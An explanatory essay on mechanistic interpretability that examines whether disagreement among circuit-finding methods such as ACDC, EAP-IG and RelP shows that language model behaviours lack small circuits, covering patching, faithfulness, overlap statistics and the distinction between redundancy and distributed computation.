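# Does disagreement among circuit-finding methods show that a behaviour has no small circuit?

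## Circuits, the methods that find them, and what distributed computation means

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the source of a given behaviour. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal computations turn inputs into outputs. Researchers found the first circuits in language models through manual experiments on one behaviour at a time. Since 2023 they have also had circuit-finding methods, which automatically select a circuit for a given model and behaviour.

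Different methods often select different circuits for the same behaviour. The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on this task in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They divided the model into 234 parts: 208 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and 26 MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons), which process the information at each word separately. For each of 1,000 sentences, each method selected the 5% of parts with the highest scores. A method's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its selections. The two circuits had no part in common, because EAP-IG's contained only MLP blocks and RelP's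 contained only attention heads.

When circuit-finding methods disagree, one could conclude that at least one of them is broken. One could also conclude that the work is spread through the whole network, so that no small part of the model does the task and each method has picked out an arbitrary slice. To judge whether lasting disagreement supports this second conclusion, we need to be clear about what the methods measure and what "distributed" means, since researchers use the word for two incompatible situations.

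### The network as a graph

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, holds a long list of numbers for each word of its input (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word). Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Every attention head and every MLP block reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer has the following form, which Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, use as the basis for their graph:

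x′ = x + Σₕ h(x) + MLP(x + Σₕ h(x))

Here x is the stream entering the layer, x′ is the stream leaving it, and h(x) is what head h adds. Since parts only add to the stream, the input to any part is the sum of the outputs of all the parts before it. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. The parts are nodes, and an edge runs from each part to every later part that can receive its output, including parts many layers later. A circuit is a subset of this graph.

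*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that most circuit research has used. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. A head takes three inputs from the stream. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what information it takes from them. The total of 32,491 depends on the convention of giving each of these three inputs its own edges. Under this convention, a head in the first layer has three incoming edges, because it can receive only the original input. A head in the second layer can also receive the outputs of the first layer's 13 parts, so it has 42, and the number keeps rising with each layer. In total, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output. With a single input per head, the same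 model would have 11,611 edges. The size of a circuit described as "1% of the edges" therefore depends on the counting convention as well as the model.

### Activation patching

An edge in this graph is only a possible influence. To find out whether it matters for a behaviour, researchers intervene on it, and the basic intervention is activation patching. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model:

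1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the experimenter stores the activation (the output numbers) of every part.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar sentence that lacks the information the task depends on. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as continuations.
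3. In the patched run, the model processes the clean sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its value from the corrupted run and lets everything after it recompute.

The change in the output is the effect of that part. On IOI, this effect is usually measured as a change in the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, with the correct name scoring higher in 99.3% of sentences. If patching a head greatly reduces the logit difference, the model needed that head.

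The converse inference is less reliable. Suppose either of two heads could do a job alone. Patching a corrupted value into one head during a clean run tests whether that head is necessary. The behaviour doesn't change, because the other head still does the job, so both heads look irrelevant. Patching a clean value into one head during a corrupted run tests whether that head is sufficient. Either head restores the behaviour by itself, so both look decisive.

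Patching is one form of ablation, the general term for replacing a part's activation to see what changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or, as above, the value on another input (interchange ablation). Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on an activation's usual value even when its variation is irrelevant to the task. They used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve information about the grammar but remove the information that one name occurs twice. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer interchange ablation, arguing that zeros and averages both put a model into states that no real input would produce.

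The choice of ablation changes what a circuit has to contain. Under interchange ablation, the parts outside the circuit still supply all the information that the clean and corrupted sentences share. Under zero ablation they supply nothing, so the circuit has to carry that shared information too.

### From patching to circuits

Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit by hand, working backwards from the output of GPT-2 small. They looked for heads that directly affected the logit difference, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on towards the input. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. In the core of the circuit, one class detects that a name has occurred twice, another steers attention away from the repeated name, and a third, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The other classes feed these steps or work against them,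 and one consists of backup heads, which take over when the experimenter removes the name movers.

The IOI circuit consists of attention heads partly because Wang and colleagues searched only among heads, which is relevant to the Gemma case. They left every MLP block running during the search. When they removed all the MLP blocks after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the method of Conmy and colleagues, automates the patching. It starts with the complete graph and works back from the output towards the input. At each edge it substitutes the corrupted activation, runs the model, and uses KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. If the gap grows by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps the edge. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. On a task that requires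 comparing years, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier manual work had already identified.

ACDC removes edges greedily, so each decision depends on the earlier ones. If either of two edges would be enough on its own, ACDC deletes the one it reaches first, and the other then becomes necessary. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of removal affected their results in one case.

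ACDC also needs a fresh run for every edge. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output measure L changes as one nudges an activation. EAP multiplies that rate, taken at the clean activation, by the distance to the corrupted activation:

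score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

EAP scores every edge in the graph using two forward passes and one backward pass, and the k edges with the largest absolute scores make up the circuit. The scores are linear approximations of the true patching effects and can be inaccurate. On a small model trained on code, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between the two (R² = 0.27). Still, EAP recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC did, averaged over three tasks.

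The guess is least accurate where the curve is flat. For example, an output measure might equal some activation up to a ceiling of 1 and stay at 1 beyond it. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted activation is 0, patching lowers the measure by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at zero. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), the variant from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight path between the corrupted and the clean input. In the example, the slope is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is one third. Multiplying that by the activation difference of 3 recovers the true effect of 1. In practice, Hanna and colleagues average over five points.

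Turning edge scores into a circuit also requires a rule for selecting edges. Syed and colleagues take the top k edges. Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search because it gave them more faithful circuits, and then discard the edges that lead nowhere.

RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) corrects the same estimate by keeping the product but replacing the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining network outputs. This technique starts with the output score and works backwards layer by layer, dividing each part's share among its inputs so that the total stays the same. In a transformer, this amounts to computing a gradient while holding certain quantities fixed, such as where each head attends. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on IOI, RelP's scores correlate with real patching effects at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the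 plain gradient estimate. That comparison does not include integrated gradients, but RelP and integrated gradients had comparable faithfulness on a different task. EAP-IG and RelP thus correct the same approximation, and each has some evidence behind it, so the result in Gemma is harder to explain than a disagreement between a good method and a bad one would be.

Edge Pruning and DiscoGP optimise over all edges together instead of scoring them one at a time. Each edge gets a mask, a value between off and on. An optimiser adjusts the masks to preserve the behaviour while switching off as many edges as possible, and ends by setting each mask fully on or off. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives an edge that is off a corrupted or average activation. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu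 and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DiscoGP, sets it to zero, so the circuit has to work with nothing else running. Yu, Niu and colleagues call a circuit of this stricter kind a sheaf, and theirs keep about 2 to 3% of the edges. The optimisation is partly random, so two runs of the same method on the same model can find different circuits.

### Faithfulness and overlap

A selected circuit is a hypothesis, and the usual test of it is faithfulness: how much of the behaviour remains when one ablates everything outside the circuit. Let m be the performance measure, for instance the logit difference. Write m(G) for its value in the full model, m(C) for its value when only circuit C is intact, and m(∅) for its value when nothing is. Then

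faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit. It can score above 1 if it leaves out parts that work against the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit fell short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56 by 0.46, so it reached 87%. They subtracted no baseline, which amounts to setting m(∅) to zero. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 85%, which is a workable standard for "small" and "enough".

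The formula leaves open the type of ablation, the measure and the size of the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that small, reasonable-seeming changes to the procedure often shift the score significantly. To address size, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods, compute faithfulness at several sizes and take the area under the curve. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that evaluations also differ in which edges they keep. Some keep only the selected edges, while others keep every outgoing edge of any part that has at least one selected edge. The second practice tests a larger circuit than the method returned.

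Faithfulness also tests only whether a circuit is sufficient. Testing whether it is necessary requires ablating the circuit, keeping the rest of the network, and checking whether the behaviour fails. Removing any large piece of a network does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from removing a random set of parts of the same number and type. Even a perfect faithfulness score has limits, because a circuit can match the full model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model arrives at them, as Bhaskar and colleagues note.

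To compare two circuits, researchers mostly use Jaccard overlap (intersection over union), which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. Suppose one method returns 10 edges, another returns 12, and 4 edges appear in both. The two circuits cover 10 + 12 − 4 = 18 different edges, so the overlap is 4/18, or about 0.22. The score ranges from 0 for circuits that share no parts to 1 for identical circuits. It can be low just because the circuits differ in size. A circuit of 10 edges that lies wholly inside a circuit of 100 has an overlap of only 0.10 with it, although the two do not contradict each other.

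### Redundant or distributed

Consider two imaginary networks that both do the IOI task with a logit difference of 3.5, which falls to zero under full ablation.

The first network contains two separate chains of 20 edges. Either chain produces the whole 3.5 by itself, and running both adds nothing, so each has a faithfulness of 1 and removing either one leaves performance unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe a network of this kind, two circuits joined by a logical OR, to show that a faithful circuit can be an incomplete account of a model.

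In the second network, 1,000 edges each add 0.0035. The best circuit of 20 edges yields 0.07, a faithfulness of 0.02. Reaching 85% takes at least 850 edges, whichever ones are chosen, because they all contribute equally.

Suppose two methods each select the top 20 edges in each network. In the first network, one method may select one chain and the other method the other, so the two lists share no edges. In the second, tiny errors in the scores decide which 20 of the 1,000 equal edges rank highest, so the two lists will typically share one edge or none. The overlap can therefore be close to zero whether both methods have found a small circuit that produces the behaviour, as in the first network, or no such circuit exists, as in the second.

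Redundancy means that a model has two or more different small circuits, each sufficient for the same behaviour. Distributed computation means that no small share of the units is enough, because many units each contribute a little. Both claims depend on the unit of analysis, the type of ablation, and what counts as "small" and "enough". For example, a behaviour could need most of a model's attention heads but only a tiny fraction of its neurons. Once these choices are fixed, the two claims exclude each other, because distributed computation rules out even one small sufficient circuit.

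Much of the literature does not distinguish redundancy from distributed computation. Chen and colleagues found pairs of different circuits for the same task. Two of their circuits for IOI in GPT-2 each use less than 4% of the edges and rank the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, yet they share only 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Chen and colleagues argue that such results favour "a more distributed view of computation in LLMs" and call their explanation the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. By the definitions above, they found redundancy. Their result is even evidence against distributed computation, at least for edges and by their measure of success, which counts any margin in favour of the right name.

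They chose the word because they hold that the alternative circuits are all active in normal operation. If so, the intact model's computation on an IOI sentence is spread over all of them, even though any one would have been enough. But this is a claim about which parts take part, and it does not imply that no small circuit suffices, since the experiment showed that one does.

There are four explanations for why methods might go on disagreeing about a behaviour:

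- The methods are at fault: a small circuit exists, and noisy estimates or arbitrary settings lead some or all of the methods away from it.
- The model is redundant: several small circuits each suffice, and different methods land on different ones.
- The units of analysis are wrong: the computation is sparse in some other units, such as learned features, and looks scattered in heads and MLP blocks because each of these takes part in many unrelated computations.
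- There is no small circuit: the behaviour depends on many small contributions in any reasonable choice of units, and every short list of parts is arbitrary.

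## How far circuit-finding methods disagree

### EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks

The Gemma 2 2B result for IOI is an extreme case from a larger comparison. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and RelP on five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B. Besides IOI, the tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic (evaluating true-or-false expressions), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of science exam questions. They built each task circuit from 1,000 example circuits, as in the Gemma case, but each example circuit held the top 10% of parts instead of the top 5%. They did this first with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts (234 to 1,188 per model), then with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks (roughly 229,000 to 350,000).

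The two methods' scores for the same parts on the same example have a mean rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their circuits for the same task have a Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 for neurons. For heads and blocks, switching the method changes a circuit more than switching the task does, since EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56.

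Part of that 0.56 comes from the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG's circuits in that model consist almost entirely of them, so they are nearly the same for every task. The circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical. In the Llama and Qwen models, EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlap less, at roughly 0.35 to 0.5. RelP's circuits contain a more even mix of heads and blocks. Their overlap between different tasks is about 0.38, which is higher than the overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task.

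For neurons the order is reversed. Circuits for different tasks barely overlap, except those for the two ARC sets, so an overlap of 0.16 between methods on the same task is comparatively high. The neurons the methods select therefore do reflect something about the task, even though the raw overlap is lower.

Both methods used the same examples, corrupted inputs and output measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues, for methods that score a model's inputs, that disagreement is informative only between methods that are meant to measure the same quantity. But Li and Subramani took RelP's gradient at the corrupted input, which estimates the effect of restoring a clean activation, while EAP-IG averages gradients along the path between the clean and corrupted inputs. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from measuring slightly different quantities.

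### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani also tested whether a task circuit describes individual examples well and whether it is specific to its task. For the first question, they measured the share of each example's circuit that is also in the task circuit. The median share is 88.6% for EAP-IG and 78.4% for RelP when circuits consist of heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% and 4.5% when they consist of neurons. A neuron-level task circuit therefore contains only a small part of what the method selects on a typical example, and the overlap of 0.16 is between two such circuits.

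For the second question, they ablated a task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks, and compared how much accuracy on that task fell. When circuits were made of heads and blocks, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the others under EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more under RelP. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points under EAP-IG and 26.8 under RelP. So many of the heads and blocks that either method finds are ones that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, EAP-IG's six task circuits share 17 parts, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are heads. One of those heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

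The circuits also differ in how much the model depends on them. When circuits were made of heads and MLP blocks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a matching random set. The extra loss averaged 56% of the model's normal accuracy for EAP-IG and 11% for RelP. The EAP-IG figure is hard to interpret because the random set has to come from outside the circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuits contain over 20 of the 26 MLP blocks, which leaves too few for a fair match. When circuits were made of neurons, the extra loss was 49% for EAP-IG and 50% for RelP, so ablating two largely different sets of neurons did about equal damage.

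Li and Subramani repeated the tests in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The feature circuits behaved much like the neuron circuits. On average, 17.3% of an example's feature circuit was in the task circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed 28.3% more of its normal accuracy than ablating another task's circuit did, compared with 29.7% more for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

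On IOI, though, ablating the 256 features in the task circuit left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each sentence's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from one sentence to the next. If so, a single list of features for the IOI circuit leaves out the ones that select the name. Their study covers models of up to 4 billion parameters and no multi-step tasks, so the pattern may differ in larger models or on harder problems.

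### Reading an overlap

Jaccard overlap is usually lower than the fraction of parts that two circuits share. If two circuits have the same size and share a fraction s of their parts, their overlap is s/(2 − s). An overlap of 0.23 therefore means that each circuit contains about 37% of the other.

It also needs a chance level. Suppose two methods each pick k edges at random from a graph with |E| edges. They will share about k²/|E| edges, and the two circuits together will cover 2k − k²/|E|. Dividing the first by the second gives

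chance overlap = k / (2|E| − k)

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Two random circuits of 200 edges overlap by 0.003, while two of 10,000 edges overlap by 0.18. An overlap of 0.18 is therefore strong agreement between two 200-edge circuits, but no more than chance would produce between two 10,000-edge circuits.

The formula also works for nodes. For circuits with 10% of a model's heads and blocks, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.05, so the observed 0.23 is between four and five times chance. For circuits of 2,242 neurons out of Gemma 2 2B's 239,616, chance overlap is about 0.005, so an overlap of 0.16 is over thirty times chance.

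This chance level assumes that every part is equally likely to appear in a circuit, which isn't true of heads and MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, each method's IOI circuit has 60 parts. EAP-IG's contains 21 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and RelP's contains 24, so they must share at least 17. Those shared blocks alone produce an overlap of 0.17, even if the circuits have no heads in common. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference in composition limits the overlap instead. EAP-IG's IOI circuit is nearly all MLP blocks and RelP's has only four, so their overlap can't exceed about 0.13.

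Unequal sizes also limit overlap. If one circuit has a edges and a larger one has b, they share at most a edges and together cover at least b, so their overlap is at most a/b. For circuits of 10 and 10,000 edges, the maximum is 0.001.

This limit matters in some real comparisons. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest IOI circuits in GPT-2 small that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. Edge Pruning needed 256 to 268 edges, depending on the random seed, while EAP-IG needed 6,498, a fifth of the graph. An Edge Pruning circuit and an EAP-IG circuit of these sizes can overlap by at most 0.04. The limit hardly matters in Li and Subramani's study, because the smaller task circuit of heads and blocks has at least about two thirds as many parts as the larger.

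High overlap isn't proof of quality either. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a method could score perfectly by returning the same circuit every time, regardless of the task. EAP-IG comes close to this in the Gemma models, where its lists are nearly identical.

### One family of methods, thousands of settings

Disagreement also appears when the family of methods stays the same and only the settings change. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied one model and one task, GPT-2 small on IOI, using EAP and closely related gradient methods from a single software library. The study varied seven choices:

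- the discovery objective
- the type of ablation
- the corrupted sentences
- the evaluation metric
- the threshold that determines circuit size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that picks the prompts

Mahale took every option from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could defend any of them. All the runs for one of the seven discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations.

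Of these combinations, 52.3% produced no circuit that met the threshold. The failure rate was 0.3% under one metric and 77.9% under another, so one of the four metrics accounted for just over half of the 7,561 remaining combinations.

Among the survivors, the median pair of circuits has an overlap of 4%. The overlap is this low mostly because the circuits differ so much in size. A third of them have 10 edges and more than a quarter have 10,000. Even if all circuits of the same size were identical and every smaller circuit lay inside every larger one, which is the most agreement these sizes allow, the median overlap would be only 5%.

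The mean overlap, 0.14, is more informative. Under the same assumption it would be 0.29, so the circuits overlap about half as much as their sizes permit. Mahale puts the mean at about 45 times chance, using the chance level for two circuits of the median size, 200 edges. Averaging the chance level over the actual pairs of sizes gives about 0.02, because random circuits of 10,000 edges overlap a good deal, and this makes the observed mean about six times chance.

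Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short description, of the kind a company might file under EU documentation rules. Each description gives the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two combinations picked at random gave different descriptions 73.2% of the time. The most common descriptions were "early layers, distributed" (41.1%) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). An auditor would get contradictory accounts of where the model does the task. "Distributed" here means only that the selected circuit is large, which does not rule out a small one that would also be enough.

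Standardising the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, still left 59.4% of pairs with different descriptions. Comparing only circuits of equal size lowered the rate to 27%. Descriptions of random circuits with the same sizes differed in 42% of pairs, so the method finds real structure. The 27% averages over circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all received the same description, and smaller circuits, whose descriptions differed in about 45% of equal-sized pairs.

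Size therefore explains much of Mahale's headline figure, but small circuits, which are the relevant ones for whether a small mechanism exists, still differ substantially in location. The circuits also agreed little better than chance on which sentences they got right. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on another model, Pythia-160M, but has not yet reported results.

### Comparisons at equal size

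Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided the size limit by comparing ACDC with EAP-IG at the same number of edges. In their copying task, the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They used five Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same corpus. The table adds the chance level, calculated from the average share of edges in ACDC's circuits.

| Pythia model | Share of edges in circuit | Chance overlap | Overlap of ACDC and EAP-IG |
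|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The overlap is lowest in the largest model, but so is the overlap expected by chance. The measured overlap rises from about three times chance in the smallest model to about twenty times chance in the largest. Even in the largest model, each method misses more than half of the edges the other selects.

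Matching the circuits' sizes left EAP-IG with too few edges to produce the behaviour in the four larger models. At ACDC's size, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy in those models, while ACDC's kept 79 to 99%. Most rows of the table therefore compare a circuit that works with one that doesn't. Giving EAP-IG more edges would have made the sizes unequal again and brought back the size limit.

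The circuits that ACDC and EAP-IG find for one task differ about as much as a single method's circuits can when the task changes slightly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task that differed in syntax, subject matter or complexity. The top 5% of edges overlapped by 0.30 to 0.66 on average.

The methods agree more on the most important parts of a circuit. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared how several methods rank the heads in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit and found that the rankings largely agree. The main exception is head 6 in layer 9, one of the original name movers. Mask-learning methods and some relevance-based ones score it highly, while integrated gradients and direct interventions rank it among the lowest. The methods also consistently give a low rank to one of the backup heads, even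 though the published circuit includes it.

When the true circuit is known, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) finds that ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP all rank its edges well. They score between about 0.90 and 0.98 on AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. But in a graph the size of GPT-2 small's, an AUROC of 0.95 still means that a circuit edge has, on average, about 1,600 outside edges ranked above it. Two methods could therefore both reach 0.95 and share few of their top 100 edges.

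Few studies directly compare which parts different methods select, because benchmarks such as *MIB* rank methods by faithfulness instead. A competition based on *MIB* offers some indirect evidence. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) combined the scores of three EAP variants with those of Edge Pruning, and the combination outperformed the baseline methods. One possible explanation is that each method's scores mix a shared signal with the method's own errors, which averaging cancels. Another is that the methods found different working circuits and the combined list included enough of each.

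## The view that the methods are at fault

Suppose a model does a task with one small circuit, and two methods each recover 60% of its parts. If both return the right number of parts and make independent mistakes, they will share about 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of their parts. The formula s/(2 − s) then gives an overlap of 0.22, almost the same as the 0.23 that Li and Subramani measured between EAP-IG and RelP. If each method recovered 90% of the circuit, the overlap would be 0.68. Mediocre methods would therefore disagree about as much as real methods do, even if the model had a small circuit.

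On this view, some of the disagreement is error. The methods estimate effects from limited data, most of them use approximations, and ACDC searches greedily. The rest arises because the methods ablate and measure in different ways, and so estimate different quantities. If these are the only causes, agreement should rise with more data, matched settings and better methods. It should also be high in models that are known to contain a small circuit.

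### Sampling noise

A method is run on only a sample of sentences, and a different sample may give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this effect for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which a sentence gives the year something began and the model has to predict a later year for its end. They varied the sentences in three ways and compared the resulting circuits. The table gives averages over tasks and models. Circuit error is the share of sentences on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

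| Change to the sentences | Mean overlap between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw them from the same dataset, with replacement (bootstrap) | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generate a new dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase them (IOI and greater-than only) | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.79 share 88% of their edges, so new sentences change EAP-IG's circuits far less than a change of method usually does. The bootstrap figure may exaggerate the effect of new sentences. The bootstrap is meant to estimate how much a result would vary across new datasets, so the first two rows should be similar if the datasets were the same size, but actual new datasets gave 0.79. In Mahale's grid, too, the random choice of prompts mattered least of the seven settings. Sampling noise is probably too small to explain most of the disagreement between methods.

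Changing the settings had larger effects. Méloux and colleagues kept the sentences fixed and ran seven combinations of EAP variant, ablation and averaging rule on the instruction-tuned Llama model. On greater-than, the overlap between the median circuit and the other six ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. The 0.57 comes from comparing circuits of 16 and 28 edges. Since 16/28 is 0.57, the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger, so the two don't really conflict. But a version of EAP-IG that interpolates between activations instead of inputs returned 17 edges, of which only 4 are in the median circuit.

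Many of these circuits also don't work. On IOI, all seven disagree with the full model on 69 to 82% of sentences. The error is 69% for both a circuit of 3 edges and one of 12, which suggests that neither does much of the task. The selection rule may be the cause. It starts with the 30 highest-scoring edges and adds more only until some path connects the input to the output, without checking whether the circuit performs the task. Instability among failed circuits is a problem with the search and gives little evidence about whether a working circuit exists.

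GPT-2 small gave lower errors and higher overlaps than the Llama models, which fits the idea that better circuits are more stable. However, its overlaps seem to cluster around several values. Random error around a single circuit would not normally produce such clusters, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that the method finds several distinct solutions. Stable circuits can still be poor. When they replaced the corrupted sentences with random noise, the strongest noise made the circuits more consistent, but they performed badly.

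### Different ablations ask different questions

In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed how much a circuit's score depends on the test. Miller and colleagues took Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which originally scored 87%, and rescored it under other reasonable procedures. Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score, while ignoring the word positions that the circuit specifies lowered it. Depending on the combination of choices, the same circuit scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

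A circuit's score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages gives (75% + 500%)/2, or 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead. They also found that scores vary widely between sentences, so a circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

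Some of these choices are arbitrary, but the choice of ablation changes what the circuit has to do. Under zero ablation, for example, an IOI circuit also has to determine that the next word should be a name.

The choice of corrupted sentence has the same effect, because patching can only reveal parts that respond to the difference between two sentences. One example in *MIB* begins "After Nick and John spent some time at the car dealership", continues with Nick offering a nail, and should end with "John". If Bob offers the nail in the corrupted sentence, no name occurs twice, and the circuit has to include the parts that detect the repetition. If the corrupted sentence begins with "John and Nick", the answer is still "John", and the comparison isolates parts that respond to the order of the names. Two error-free methods would therefore return different circuits if one used the first comparison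 and the other used the second.

Later work has standardised some of these choices. *MIB* fixes the corrupted version of every example. It also splits faithfulness into two scores, because researchers had used the word both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the model. A circuit that leaves out parts working against the right answer scores well on performance but badly on matching the model. But the choice of which edges to keep still matters a great deal. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of a selected part raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

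Mismatched questions explain some of the disagreement in the literature. In Mahale's grid, the combination of ablation and corrupted sentences accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. But mismatched questions can't explain all of it, because EAP-IG and RelP disagreed even when they used the same corrupted inputs and output measure.

### Overlap and faithfulness

Low overlap would matter less if the methods agreed on the few edges that affect the behaviour most. Overlap counts every edge equally, but Hanna and colleagues found that a single edge can determine whether a circuit works. Two circuits could therefore share nearly all their edges even though only one of them works. On subject–verb agreement, plain EAP's circuits in GPT-2 small failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG's did much better. One reason is that EAP gave a low score to an edge that a circuit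 for this task needs, the one from the input to the first MLP block.

To see how well overlap predicts faithfulness, they ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated overall, at 0.86 for shared nodes and 0.83 for shared edges. Much of this correlation came from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks. Overlap predicted little in the middle of the range. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming an object's category have a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit retained 61% of performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit retained only 20% on categories. The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains part of the difference.

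Hanna and colleagues also compared the approximate scores with exact patching of every edge. On IOI, circuits from exact patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when scored with the logit difference. That gap is the kind of measurement error this view depends on. But on the category task, EAP-IG scored with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and exact patching did not. Some error therefore remains without the approximation. Exact patching measures each edge's effect alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together.

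They also argue for a single right answer. Many circuits may be faithful, but a circuit that is also complete, meaning it leaves out nothing important, "should be relatively unique". If a model had two redundant chains, the complete circuit would include both, and two methods that each found one chain would each have half of the circuit. Few methods aim for completeness, and nobody has an easy way to test it in an ordinary model.

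### Models with a known circuit

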